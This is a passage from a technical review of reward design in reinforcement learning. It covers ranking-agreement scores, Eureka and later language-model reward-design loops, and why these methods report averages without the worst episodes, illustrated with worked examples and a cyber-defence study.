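While the true reward was uncertain, Liampas's cautious robots often stayed near the start and gave up most of the reward, a problem called blindness to success. One version subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average reward. Liampas warns that a large enough multiple could make a robot choose a harmful action simply because its reward is certain. Sarykalin and colleagues' objection to subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation also applies here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as lava, and they expect that the probability distribution would be better used to ask the designer follow-up questions.

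### A score for agreement with a person's ranking

A designer can also check a reward function directly, without training an agent on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of one episode. A person who knows the task ranks a set of trajectories, and the reward function ranks the same set by return. If there are no ties, the score is

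(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The full formula, Kendall's tau-b, also handles ties. The score depends only on the order, so multiplying a reward function by ten doesn't change it.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The study used the hunger and thirst task, for which many of Booth and colleagues' participants had written faulty rewards. In each round, participants chose between two ready-made reward functions. All participants could see an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips. They worked under three conditions: with no further help, with the score for each function, and with the score plus a plot that compared the rankings. A choice was correct if agents trained on that function did better at the task.

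| Information shown | Correct choices | Workload (scale of 1 to 7) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| With the score | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| With the score and the plot | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the differences in time were not. Most participants liked the version with the plot best, though the plot hardly changed how often they chose correctly. One participant explained that it showed exactly which trajectories the reward function had ranked differently from the expert.

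The test favoured the score in two ways. First, Muslimani and colleagues ranked the trajectories by the task's own measure of success instead of asking a human expert, and they used the same measure to decide which reward function was better. Second, the gap between the two reward functions was usually fairly large. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse function averaged fewer than two steps without hunger per episode, while agents trained on the better one averaged 30 to 52.

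Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Another 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. One of the paper's authors had judged 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change to the weights, all 11 saw the return of each clip, so they could check whether the preferred clip in a pair had the higher return. Six also saw the alignment score. Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on each participant's final reward function and ran 125 test landings.

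Agents trained with reward functions from the group with the score landed on the pad in 63% of tests, against 20% for the other group. The group with the score also reported a workload about 30% lower, though it made nearly as many changes to the weights, an average of 44 against 50. Even this group's reward functions did much worse than the task's standard one, which succeeded every time.

With so few participants, the averages depend on one or two people. If the published standard errors describe the spread across participants, the control group's 20% average must come from one person whose reward function succeeded nearly every time and four whose functions almost never did. By the same arithmetic, at least one of the six people with the score wrote a reward function that succeeded in fewer than a quarter of the tests.

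Still, this is the closest experimental evidence on whether an extra number helps designers. The control group already had the returns, and the score condensed them into a single figure that participants could try to raise. A tail statistic may not help as much. The score updated immediately, without training an agent, so participants could try dozens of weightings in one session. A designer comparing rewards by their bad episodes would have to train an agent on each reward and then run enough episodes to estimate the tail.

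### Could a ranking express a dislike of bad tails?

The score is also defined for lotteries over trajectories, which Muslimani and colleagues call trajectory distributions. In their driving example, the reward function returns 10 for a safe arrival, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If a person ranks only these three trajectories, the reward function orders every pair the same way and scores a perfect 1. But a car could crash on almost one drive in six, arrive safely on the rest, and still have a higher expected return than a parked car.

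The fault appears when the person also ranks a car that arrives on 90% of drives and crashes on the other 10%. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above the parked car, while most people would rank it below. One of the six pairs is now in the wrong order, and the score falls to (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. To correct the order, the designer would have to set the return of a crash below −90. If the person also preferred the parked car to one that crashes on 0.1% of drives, the crash return would have to be below −9,990. A designer could therefore use a few such lotteries to convert a person's tolerance for rare disasters into a penalty, much as Knox and colleagues' break-even calculation does.

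However, the score does not weight errors by severity, so ranking a fatal drive above a safe one counts exactly as much as ranking two nearly identical drives in the wrong order.

There are also attitudes to the tail that no reward function can express, because a reward function always ranks options by expected return. Suppose a designer scores outcomes at 10, 0 and −50 as before, but ranks options by their worst 5% of outcomes and uses the mean only to break ties. This designer prefers the parked car to the one that crashes on 10% of drives. Now suppose each option has an even chance of being replaced by a certain crash. The worst 5% is −50 for both, so the designer switches to the car that drives, because its mean of −23 beats −25. No reward function can reproduce both choices, because replacing each option with a crash half the time halves the difference between their expected returns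 but never reverses it.

Few designers would deploy either car in the second pair, so this conflict may rarely matter. A bigger practical problem is that people may find it hard to rank lotteries with small probabilities. Both user studies compared only single trajectories, so they did not test whether practitioners can rank such lotteries consistently.

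## What Eureka reports to the language model that writes the reward

The practitioners in Muslimani and colleagues' studies could watch clips of single trajectories, but the language model that writes the reward in Eureka is never shown an episode. It receives a few rows of training statistics, each averaged over many simulated robots. Later systems adopted much of this design, so the gaps in Eureka's feedback matter beyond Eureka.

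### Four hundred candidates

Ma and colleagues built Eureka around the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The model receives a short description of the task, such as making a humanoid robot run as fast as possible, and source code from the simulated environment without any existing reward. A script trims this code to the part that computes the agent's observations, which shows the model what variables a reward could use. The model must return the total reward and each of its components, so Eureka can log every component during training.

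GPT-4 then writes 16 reward functions independently. Some have errors that stop them running, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. Eureka trains one agent with each working candidate, measures the agents' fitness and picks the candidate whose agent has the highest. The next prompt contains this reward function and a report on its training, called the reward reflection. GPT-4 writes 16 revisions, and the search continues for five rounds in total. Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times for each task, for a total of up to 400 candidates per task.

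Eureka trains each candidate reward only once, so a lucky seed can decide which one wins a round. The prompt to GPT-4 keeps only the latest winner and its reflection, so it contains nothing about how the 15 losing candidates behaved. The reflection is therefore almost all the evidence GPT-4 has when it revises a reward.

### Reading a reflection

One published reflection comes from a task in which a simulated robot hand turns an object to a series of target orientations. The candidate reward had a single component, which rewarded closeness to the target orientation. Eureka took ten snapshots, one every 300 training epochs, and the reflection lists all ten values in each row. The table condenses them.

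| Row | First snapshot | Next eight snapshots | Last snapshot | Max | Mean | Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation reward | 0.03 | between 0.30 and 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Success rate | 0.00 | rising from 0.83 to 7.71 | 8.83 | 9.29 | 4.81 | 0.00 |
| Episode length | 7.07 | between 378.06 and 415.43 | 434.24 | 482.35 | 396.02 | 7.07 |

The "success rate" is the fitness. In this task it counts the targets the hand reaches in a row, so it can exceed 1. Every maximum is higher than all ten snapshots, so the last three columns must also cover the epochs between snapshots.

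The minimum of 7.07 is the lowest average episode length in any snapshot taken during training; a single episode can't last 7.07 steps. Ma and colleagues mention in an appendix that the feedback uses the mean across environment instances, the copies of the simulation that run in parallel. Here all three minima equal the values in the first snapshot, from when the hand had barely begun to learn, so they contain no information about the trained agent's worst episodes.

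Those episodes could be very bad without changing any number in the table. A final average length of about 434 steps could mean that every episode lasted about 434 steps, or that nine in ten lasted 480 steps and the rest lasted 20.

GPT-4's reply shows how the format can mislead. It remarked that the episode lengths had "quite some variance", which could indicate that the agent performed inconsistently during training. Most of the spread came from the first snapshot, since the other nine were all between 378 and 434. GPT-4 then added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, to encourage stable behavior.

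The new penalty was almost zero for a hand that spun the object very fast. It was zero up to a speed of 5 and exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) above it, so it fell from nearly 1 just over the threshold to 0.007 at a speed of 5.5. Fitness still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, perhaps because of a lucky seed, but a rise in average fitness couldn't show whether the penalty worked as intended. The average penalty would be near zero both for a hand that never exceeded the threshold and for one that far exceeded it. A list of the fastest 5% of spins would have distinguished the two.

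### What happens to agent A's crashes

Agent A, which returns 100 in 96% of episodes and −100 when it crashes in the other 4%, would fare well in this format. Suppose it crashes in 70% of episodes at the first snapshot and improves steadily until it reaches 4%. With return as the fitness measure, its row might read:

−40, −20, 20, 50, 70, 80, 86, 90, 92, 92. Max: 92, Mean: 52, Min: −40.

The last two snapshots come from an agent that still crashes in one episode out of 25, but nothing in the row distinguishes it from agent C, which has the same mean and never crashes. The minimum of −40 is the average return of an early version of the agent, not the return of a crash (−100) or the average of the worst 5% of episodes (−60). It would still be −40 if the finished agent stopped crashing.

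The separate rows for reward components could help, because a crash penalty with its own row would show the average penalty. But these rows average over time steps as well as over copies of the simulation. In a reflection for the running humanoid, one component was always above 1 per step, yet its row stayed near 3.3 while episodes lasted about 130 steps, so the row could not be an episode total. If agent A received a separate penalty of 100 per crash and its episodes lasted about 400 steps, a 4% crash rate would appear as roughly −0.01. A 1% crash rate would appear as −0.0025, which rounds to zero at two decimal places.

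If the values reported for a penalty are all zero, the model could delete it. The prompt that accompanies each reflection advises GPT-4 to rewrite the whole reward if the success rate is always near zero, and to rescale any component that is much larger than the others. It also advises GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or discard any component that hardly changes during training. In the humanoid example, GPT-4 discarded a tracking reward because all its values were 0. That was reasonable for a reward the agent never collected, but a penalty can average near zero because it is working.

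Eureka would catch such a mistake if crashes became common, since the fitness would fall, but it could miss a smaller increase. If agent A's crash rate rose from 1% to 4%, its mean return would fall from 98 to 92, and a candidate with that higher crash rate would still win the round if it gained seven points in some other way.

### Scores from the best checkpoint

The scores for the final reward functions also leave out bad checkpoints, because Ma and colleagues count only the best of ten checkpoints in each of five training runs. For example, in a task where two robot hands throw and catch an object, the reflection for the reward that human experts had written shows the success rate rising to 0.25 and then falling to 0.03 at the last snapshot. But the paper lists the reward's success rate as 0.33, the highest value at any time.

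This score is sensible for a designer who saves and tests every checkpoint and deploys the best, but poor for one who deploys the final checkpoint. In this case the snapshots given to GPT-4 showed the collapse, but it wrote that success rates were "improving over time". A more recent model might well read the row correctly, but adding a statistic to the feedback doesn't guarantee that the designer will use it.

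Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those of the researchers who had designed the tasks. Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks from one benchmark and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks from another, or 83% of the tasks overall. The abstract describes this as outperforming human experts, although the count includes ties. Eureka's score on each task was the best from the five searches, whereas the humans had only one reward function per task. However, the training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which probably put Eureka at a disadvantage.

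The abstract also gives an average improvement of 52%, measured on a scale where training directly on the fitness measure scores 0 and the human reward scores 1. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, to keep a few very large successes from dominating. Because of the lower limit, a reward that did worse than training directly on the fitness measure would count as 0, however much worse it did.

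For the 100 training runs on the two-handed tasks, Eureka reports the mean, median and interquartile mean. The interquartile mean drops the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging, so the 25 worst agents don't affect it. All these figures measure how well Eureka's rewards usually work when training goes well. That was the main thing in doubt in 2023, and the results were impressive. They don't show whether Eureka's rewards produced more or fewer disastrous episodes than the human-written ones.

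One experiment bears on whether richer feedback helps a language model. Ma and colleagues removed the component rows from the reflection and left only the snapshots of fitness. Averaged over the nine tasks of the first benchmark, the normalized score fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots. They explain that a single fitness figure doesn't show why a reward works or fails. An average that includes a few terrible episodes could have the same problem, but both versions of the feedback contained only averages, so the experiment didn't test a tail statistic.

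### When the success rate is enough

There is a good defence of leaving the lower tail out. When fitness is only 1 for success or 0 for failure, the mean already determines the whole distribution, as in the cube example. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average of the worst fraction α of episodes is

CVaR = max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α).

When each episode either succeeds or fails, CVaR is the share of successes among the worst fraction α of episodes, so it is 0 if at least a fraction α of all episodes fail. For a 5% tail, an agent that succeeds in 99% of episodes has a CVaR of 0.8, and one that succeeds in 96% has a CVaR of 0.2. Agents that succeed in 95% and in 50% of episodes both get 0. CVaR is therefore less informative here than the mean, since it can tie two agents that the mean ranks differently but can never reverse their order.

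How much the defence protects Eureka depends on how its tasks score fitness. The 29 tasks fall into the following groups, based on the formulas in Ma and colleagues' appendix.

| Fitness measure | Tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 19 two-handed tasks; opening a cabinet | 20 |
| Full, half or no credit | Pushing two blocks to their goals | 1 |
| Time before a fall | Balancing a pole; balancing a ball | 2 |
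| Distance or error from a target | Hovering quadcopter; four-legged robot following set speeds | 2 |
| Forward progress | Running four-legged "ant"; running humanoid | 2 |
| Successes in a row | Two robot hands turning an object | 2 |

For 20 of the 29 tasks, then, a tail statistic of the fitness would have added nothing to an accurate success rate. But Eureka prints only two decimal places, so a success rate of 99.6% appears as 1.00. To see failures rarer than about one in 200, a designer would need more digits and enough episodes to make them meaningful. The overall success rate also can't show whether the failures share a cause, such as one starting position from which the agent always fails. Success rates for each starting position, which are still averages, would reveal such a position.

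The defence fails for the other nine tasks. Suppose a ball-balancing episode lasts at most 500 steps. One agent balances the ball for all 500 steps in 96% of episodes and drops it immediately in the rest, while a second agent always drops it after 480 steps. Both have a mean fitness and mean episode length of 480, so Eureka's feedback would give the same final figures for both. The 5% CVaR is 100 for the first agent and 480 for the second. A designer would probably look for a difficult starting position in the first case and a slow drift in the second, and these problems would need different revisions to the reward.

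When a task can give half credit, the mean score no longer determines the lower tail. Ma and colleagues describe all 20 two-handed tasks as success or failure, but their formula for the task with two blocks gives 0.5 when only the left block reaches its goal. A mean of 0.9 could come from an agent that completes the task in 90% of episodes and scores 0 in the rest, or from one that completes it in 80% and scores 0.5 in the rest. In the worst tenth of episodes, the first agent averages 0 and the second averages 0.5.

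### Harm outside the fitness measure

The defence also holds only if the success flag records everything the designer cares about. The cabinet task counts as a success once the door is open far enough, whether the robot pulls it gently or wrenches it. Suppose a robot always opens the door but damages it in 4% of episodes. Its mean success rate is 100%, and so is the average over its worst 5% of episodes. To detect the damage, the designer would need a separate measurement, such as the force on the handle, and could then look at its worst values.

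Ma and colleagues acknowledge that fitness may not match what people want, and they tested a version of Eureka in which a person's comments replace the numerical reflection. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round for a running humanoid, and a person watched the result and described what was wrong. The first agent moved forward in squat jumps. After revisions, it waddled with its torso low and then hopped on one foot. Fitness for this task measures forward progress, so these gaits would not necessarily score badly. Twenty students compared videos of the final agent and the best agent from the automated search. A large majority preferred the one trained with human comments, although it ran somewhat more slowly.

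These faults affected the agent's usual behavior, so anyone watching a typical episode could see them. A gait that went wrong in one episode out of 25 would be much easier to miss in a short video. To catch it, the person would need to see the worst episodes, ranked by something like torso height.

In one exchange in this experiment, GPT-4 fixed the hopping but dropped the penalty for a low torso that it had added earlier to stop the waddling. The person noticed the omission in the code and asked for the penalty back, and GPT-4 restored it. In the automated loop, nobody reads the code, and the next prompt contains only the latest reward and its reflection. If the waddle came back in a few episodes, the average forward progress might barely change, and GPT-4 would have no reason to restore the penalty.

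## Feedback in later automated methods, and why the lower tail is missing

Methods that followed Eureka search more widely, reuse trained agents or add a second model as a judge, but most still show the reward designer averages. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* classifies the feedback that each of the 14 methods in its benchmark, BIRD, gives. Two have no loop in which an agent trains and the designer then sees the result. The other 12 fall into six groups.

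| Feedback to the designer | Methods |
|---|---|
| Score | LaRes, LIMEN |
| Score and component statistics | Eureka, DrEureka, ROSKA, R\*, RF-Agent, REvolve |
| Score, component statistics and trajectories | CARD |
| Score and written critique | RDA |
| Component statistics and written critique | Gran Turismo |
| Written critique | Text2Reward |

The score is usually the benchmark's fitness measure, averaged over test episodes, and the component statistics are rows like Eureka's. Eight of the twelve methods provide nothing beyond these. To learn about a single bad episode, the designer needs another kind of feedback, such as a trajectory, a video or a comment. CARD, RDA, Gran Turismo and Text2Reward provide such feedback, as did the original REvolve, which relied on people. The table lists REvolve's automated version.

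### How a bad episode can get through

CARD, introduced by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, comes closest to showing the designer the lower tail. A language model writes one reward function per round, and an ordinary program assembles the feedback. The program reports the average return, episode length, success rate and component totals at intervals during training, much as Eureka does. After training, it runs the agent again and prints the episodes with the highest and lowest returns as text, including each episode's return, a success flag and samples of the rewards and observations.

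If agent A crashed in one of these runs, the feedback to the language model would include the crash. With ten runs, the chance of at least one crash is about a third. But a single episode can't show the crash rate, and the program appears to rank episodes by the candidate's own reward. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's driving reward is higher for a crash halfway than for a safe stop there, so if the runs contained one of each, the program would present the safe stop as the worst episode.

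Sun and colleagues removed each type of feedback in turn on three simulated robot tasks and report that success dropped each time. They removed the best and worst episodes together, so the test doesn't show what the worst one contributed. In their worked example, where a robot must unlock a door, the designer revised the reward after seeing the best and worst episodes, and the agent did no better. Success rose after the next revision, which followed feedback that compared the returns of successful and failed episodes. The designer then added a large reward for completing the task.

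CARD also uses that comparison to reject poor reward functions without training agents on them. As defined, it is a worst-case test, in which the lowest average reward per step among successful episodes must exceed the highest among failed ones. In practice, Sun and colleagues accept a reward function if the share of correctly ordered pairs exceeds 0.8. If one failure in ten earned more than every success and the rest earned less, 90% of the pairs would still be in the right order, and the reward function would pass.

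*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) uses video instead. Its system, RDA, uses a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) to split the instruction into subtasks. The model then processes video of several episodes by each agent, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains each score. RDA keeps the candidate with the highest average score and condenses the explanations into a summary of recurring faults.

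In one task, a humanoid robot had to push a box with its hands, but it reached the goal by leaning its torso against the box. The model detected the weak hand contact, and the revised reward counted moving the box only while both hands touched it. A success rate could not have shown this fault, because the robot was already succeeding. In a test on two tasks with three seeds each, adding the video analysis raised the agents' alignment score from 0.35 to 0.82 and their success rate from 55% to 83%. The alignment score is another vision-language model's rating of how closely the agent followed the instruction, so it may miss the same faults as the model inside RDA. Still, this is good evidence that examining episodes can reveal faults that averages don't show.

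But the torso-pushing was the robot's usual behaviour. Rare faults are harder for RDA to detect, because it averages the scores and looks for faults that recur. The BIRD team's version of RDA gives the judge 20 evenly spaced frames from each of three episodes per agent. Three episodes from agent A would include a crash only 12% of the time. In a 1,000-step episode, the frames are about 50 steps apart, so a ten-step collision would appear in a frame about one time in five.

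Some harms barely show on video. The simulated care robot that pressed on a patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons did well on the benchmark's reference reward but poorly on a separate reward for the patient's preferences. Two of the paper's authors watched clips from the same group of care tasks and rated how fully the robot had completed each one. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark score at only 0.36, against 0.78 for a set of simpler robot-arm tasks. They often couldn't tell from the camera's distance whether the tool was touching the patient. Either a row with the highest contact forces or the episode's score on the preference reward would have exposed the danger.

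In the interactive version of Text2Reward and in the original REvolve, the feedback depends on what people notice in videos of the agent. Text2Reward's language model revises the reward using a viewer's written comments. REvolve was built for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to quantify. People compare pairs of videos and write critiques for the next prompt, and each candidate's fitness is an Elo rating, as used to rank chess players by wins and losses. The Gran Turismo method, named after the racing game, automates the comparison by having one model describe pairs of clips and another pick the better agent.

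An agent that crashes in a clip would probably lose that comparison, and the viewer would probably comment on the crash. But an Elo rating depends only on which agent wins, so a loss from a fatal crash lowers it no more than a loss from a clumsy turn. Suppose viewers prefer agent A in every comparison with a safe rival except those where A crashes, and A crashes in 4% of them. Agent A then wins 96% of comparisons, which corresponds to a rating about 550 points above the rival's. The critiques could still mention the crashes, but agent A would rank higher.

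### Thirty design choices

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also tests 30 individual design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applies, and training agents on nine tasks with five seeds per combination. Six tasks use a simulated robot arm, and three come from a standard set of physics simulations. To put the tasks on a common scale, the paper divides each task's change in benchmark score by the baseline's standard deviation, then averages the results.

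Only four choices clearly helped:

- testing the checkpoint with the highest return under the candidate's own reward
- summarising the feedback
- using task success as the fitness measure
- giving the language model a history of four turns

Per-component feedback did not clearly help, either alone or with instructions to output the components separately, whereas Eureka's score dropped when Ma and colleagues removed the component rows. The results are compatible, since the tasks and language models differed and an unclear effect may still be real. But they suggest that feedback that helps in one system may do little in another.

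None of the 30 descriptions mentions CVaR, a percentile or the worst episodes. The only doubtful case is "numeric reflection", which the paper doesn't define, though the name suggests training statistics like Eureka's.

Even if the team had included a tail statistic, their measure could have missed its main benefit. Suppose a designer sees agent A's tail and writes a more cautious reward. The new agent crashes in 1% of episodes instead of 4%, and its ordinary episodes return 94 instead of 100 under the same fixed measure. The 5% CVaR rises from −60 to 55, but the mean stays at 92, so a test that compares average scores would show no improvement.

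Many of the tasks also leave little room for any feedback to help. In a separate experiment, the BIRD team gave Eureka a fixed budget of 16 candidates on ten robot-arm tasks. Eureka wrote them either in a single round, without feedback, or over several rounds, using the results of earlier ones. The number of rounds made little difference on seven of the tasks, but a single round did worst on the other three. Feedback therefore mattered mainly when the first candidates had not already solved the task.

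### Drawdown, safety costs and warnings

Trading is one field where a reward designer does see a measure of bad outcomes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, use a language model to design the reward and some of the inputs for an agent that manages a portfolio of five stocks and cash. A drawdown is the portfolio's fall from its earlier peak, and the reward contains a penalty for it:

reward = portfolio return − λ × drawdown² + other terms.

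The language model sets λ and selects two to four rules from a list of seven, such as penalties for heavy trading or for holding too much of one stock. The formula squares the drawdown, so it penalizes a 20% drawdown four times as much as a 10% one. The feedback after training includes the return, the drawdown and risk-adjusted performance, and the language model may strengthen the risk rules in response if the drawdown is high.

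The maximum drawdown is the worst fall within one trading period, whereas the lower tail consists of the worst of many episodes. A portfolio that rises from 100 to 120, falls to 90 and finishes at 130 has a return of 30% and a maximum drawdown of 25%. The final return alone would not show that fall. But a designer who saw only the average drawdown over many episodes could still miss one ruinous episode.

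The results don't isolate the effect of showing the designer the drawdown, because GIFT changed the inputs and several parts of the reward at once. Wu and colleagues compared GIFT with an agent that used the original reward and inputs. GIFT's maximum drawdown was smaller in all six test periods for technology stocks, but larger in four of the first five for energy stocks.

Safe reinforcement learning usually scores harm separately, with a cost function. *E2CFD* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write cost functions and adds them to the agent's reward as penalties. The language model also writes the fitness function used to judge the results. In the paper's example, an agent's fitness score is its average return if its average cost stays within a limit, and a large negative number otherwise.

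A limit on average cost can permit rare disasters. Suppose the limit is 10, as in one of the experiments, and there is no discounting. An agent with a cost of 0 in 96% of episodes and 200 in the rest has an average cost of 8, although the average over its worst 5% of episodes is 160. This agent meets the limit, while one with a cost of 11 in every episode does not. A limit of zero removes this problem if costs are never negative, because a single violation raises the average above zero, but the designer still needs enough episodes to observe one.

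E2CFD's strictest safety requirement is that almost every episode stays within the limit. To check it, Wang and colleagues plotted the distribution of costs for the finished agents, including the quartiles and outliers. They also reported how often agents entered a hazardous area, which was in 22% of episodes for an ordinary agent and between 0% and 3.9% for four versions of E2CFD. These are useful measures of rare harm, but the paper doesn't describe giving them to the language model during the search.

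A designer may also need help interpreting the statistics. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied tasks where the agent gets little reward until it finishes, such as finding a key and unlocking a door in a small grid world. One reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles and finished the task only about 5% of the time. If the mean reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20% after a short training run, their program warns the language model that the agent may be collecting intermediate rewards without finishing.

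They compared three kinds of feedback on two of the tasks, with about ten seeds for each.

| Feedback | Success, key and door | Success, corridor with key |
|---|---|---|
| Averages only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Averages and a fixed list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Averages, the list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The fixed list accounts for much of the improvement, and the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. This suggests that a bare line such as "5% CVaR: −60" might help less than one with a note that the agent may be failing badly in a few episodes. Warnings can also mislead. When Wang and colleagues removed the warning about intermediate rewards, success in the corridor task rose from 71% to 100%, though with only three seeds. They later gave the fixed guidance to both a single-attempt designer and one that could revise its reward. They tested three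 language models on two tasks, and after correcting for multiple tests, they found no significant difference between the designers in any of the six comparisons.

Agent A would not trigger the warnings in any case, because its 96% success rate is far above the 20% threshold. The loop also stops once the success rate reaches a target, so it can end when only rare failures remain.

### Why designers see averages

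None of these papers appears to explain why its designer sees no tail statistic. Some state relevant facts, but linking those facts to the omission is an inference.

The objective is one likely cause of the missing lower tail. The BIRD team, like Ma and colleagues, aim to maximise expected fitness, which gives a designer no formal reason to ask for the worst 5% of episodes. Lee and colleagues define the goal more loosely, as the highest score for how well the agent's behaviour matches the instruction. That score could cover the worst episodes, but RDA still averages over all episodes, so the expected-fitness objective can't be the whole explanation.

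Automated searches also need a quick way to rank candidates. Eight of the twelve methods in BIRD's classification rank by the benchmark score, and most then revise the winner or a small group of leaders. This may be why CVaR is missing, but that is again an inference, and a weak one, because CVaR is also a single number and could be used to rank candidates. The selection rule does limit what a tail statistic could achieve as feedback, because a search that keeps only the candidate with the highest mean can discard a safer one before the designer sees the lower tail of its returns.

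The choice of benchmarks probably matters more. In ten of the 21 tasks in BIRD's main comparison, an episode can only succeed or fail, so the success rate already determines the tail. An episode of these tasks counts as a success if the robot achieves the goal at any step, even if it then knocks the object away. The other 11 tasks have graded scores, such as walking speed or distance from a target, so the tail could add information there.

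Many agents also still fail too often for the tail to be the main concern. On four humanoid tasks, agents succeeded in 42% of episodes with RDA's rewards and 52% with Eureka's, so the worst 5% of episodes would all be failures. But on 12 tabletop tasks, RDA's success rate was already 90%. As methods improve, more of the remaining problems will be rare ones.

A shortage of test episodes is a good reason for leaving tail statistics out of methods that rely on video. Lee and colleagues say the vision-language model's limited context length and high cost constrain diagnosis, though they don't connect these limits to the lower tail. With three videos, the 5% CVaR is the score of the worst one. Numerical returns are much easier to collect. Lee and colleagues trained their tabletop agents in 2,048 copies of the simulation at once, and a designer could test a finished agent the same way.

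Prompt length is a weaker explanation for the missing lower tail. Sun and colleagues treat the number of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, as a major concern. Yet CARD, which includes two whole episodes in sampled form, used about 14,000 tokens per task, while Eureka used about 663,000, mainly because Eureka generates many candidates. A row of CVaR values would add very few tokens to either. Length may be a better reason to leave out long transcripts of bad episodes, since summarised feedback was one of the four choices that clearly helped in BIRD.

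Finally, developers have had no evidence that tail statistics help. BIRD concludes that design choices based on intuition often fail to carry over to new tasks and methods, and many of its own ideas brought no clear gain. That is a fair reason to be cautious about adding another statistic. But tail statistics may be useful but untested, and BIRD's experiments cover only robot control. Using tail statistics is at least practical, since TAILOR, a loop in which a language model writes heuristics instead of rewards, already scores its candidates on their worst 5% of cases.

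## Cyber-defence rewards compared by their worst episodes

Most automated loops leave bad episodes out of both the designer's feedback and the final evaluation. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) includes them in the evaluation. The researchers trained agents to defend simulated computer networks under several ready-made reward functions, then compared the functions by the average episode and by the worst 5% of episodes.

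### Five rewards and one yardstick

The study used two simulators. Yawning Titan simulates a chain of 2 to 50 machines, called nodes. An attacker enters at a fixed point and attacks in 90% of time steps, and its attacks never fail. The defending agent can scan the network, restore a node or, in an extended version, place a decoy. MiniCAGE is closer to a company network, with 13 machines in three groups. The attacker has to work through the user and enterprise machines to reach an operational server, and the defender chooses among 145 actions. Episodes last 100 steps in both simulators.

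Simulators of this kind usually come with a dense reward function, which penalises many different states and actions. Bates and colleagues suspected that sparse rewards, which are given only in one or two clear situations, might work better.

| Reward function | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | +1 if no node is compromised and the attacker is still in the user group |
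| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised node | Not tested |
| Complex dense negative | −1 per compromised node, plus costs for actions | The simulator's standard reward |

Returns under five different rewards are not comparable, so Bates and colleagues needed a separate fitness measure. They counted compromised nodes:

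score for one step = the larger of (nodes compromised during the step, nodes compromised at its end).

The count during the step matters because the attacker may seize a node that the defender restores before the step ends, and the rewards depend only on the final state. When the attacker moved first in Yawning Titan, agents trained on the sparse positive reward had a mean return of 100, the highest possible. Their worst 5% of episodes must therefore also have returned 100, although the attacker held a node at some point in 90% of the steps. No statistic of the return could have shown this, though no defender could have prevented it in that setting.

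For each reward and each setting, Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents from different seeds and tested them for 1,000 episodes. Lower scores are better, so the bad tail is the 5% of episodes with the highest scores.

### Where the two rankings agree and where they reverse

The table gives the average number of compromised nodes per step for agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm. The Yawning Titan figures come from the version with decoys and are averages across all network sizes and orders of play.

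| Reward function | Yawning Titan, mean | Yawning Titan, worst 5% | MiniCAGE, mean | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | n/a | n/a |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |

In Yawning Titan, the five rewards rank in the same order by their worst 5% of episodes as by their mean. The tail adds almost nothing because even the worst episodes are only 5% to 8% worse than average. The two rankings differ in a few individual settings. With five nodes and no decoys, for example, the sparse positive-negative reward is slightly better than the dense negative one on the mean (1.23 against 1.26, where lower is better) but clearly worse on the worst 5% (1.97 against 1.32).

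In MiniCAGE, the order of the top three rewards reverses when they are ranked by their lower tail instead of their mean. The sparse positive reward has the best mean and the worst tail of the three, while the simulator's standard reward has the worst mean and the best tail. Bates and colleagues found the same reversal when they repeated the experiment with another algorithm, DQN, so it is probably not an accident of one set of training runs.

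The sparse positive reward results in 0.12 fewer compromised nodes than the standard reward on average, but 1.09 more in the worst 5% of episodes. If a designer scored each reward by a weighted average of these two statistics, the standard reward would score better once the tail received more than about a tenth of the weight. According to the paper's abstract, sparse rewards produce lower-risk policies. That fits the Yawning Titan results, but not the comparison with MiniCAGE's standard reward.

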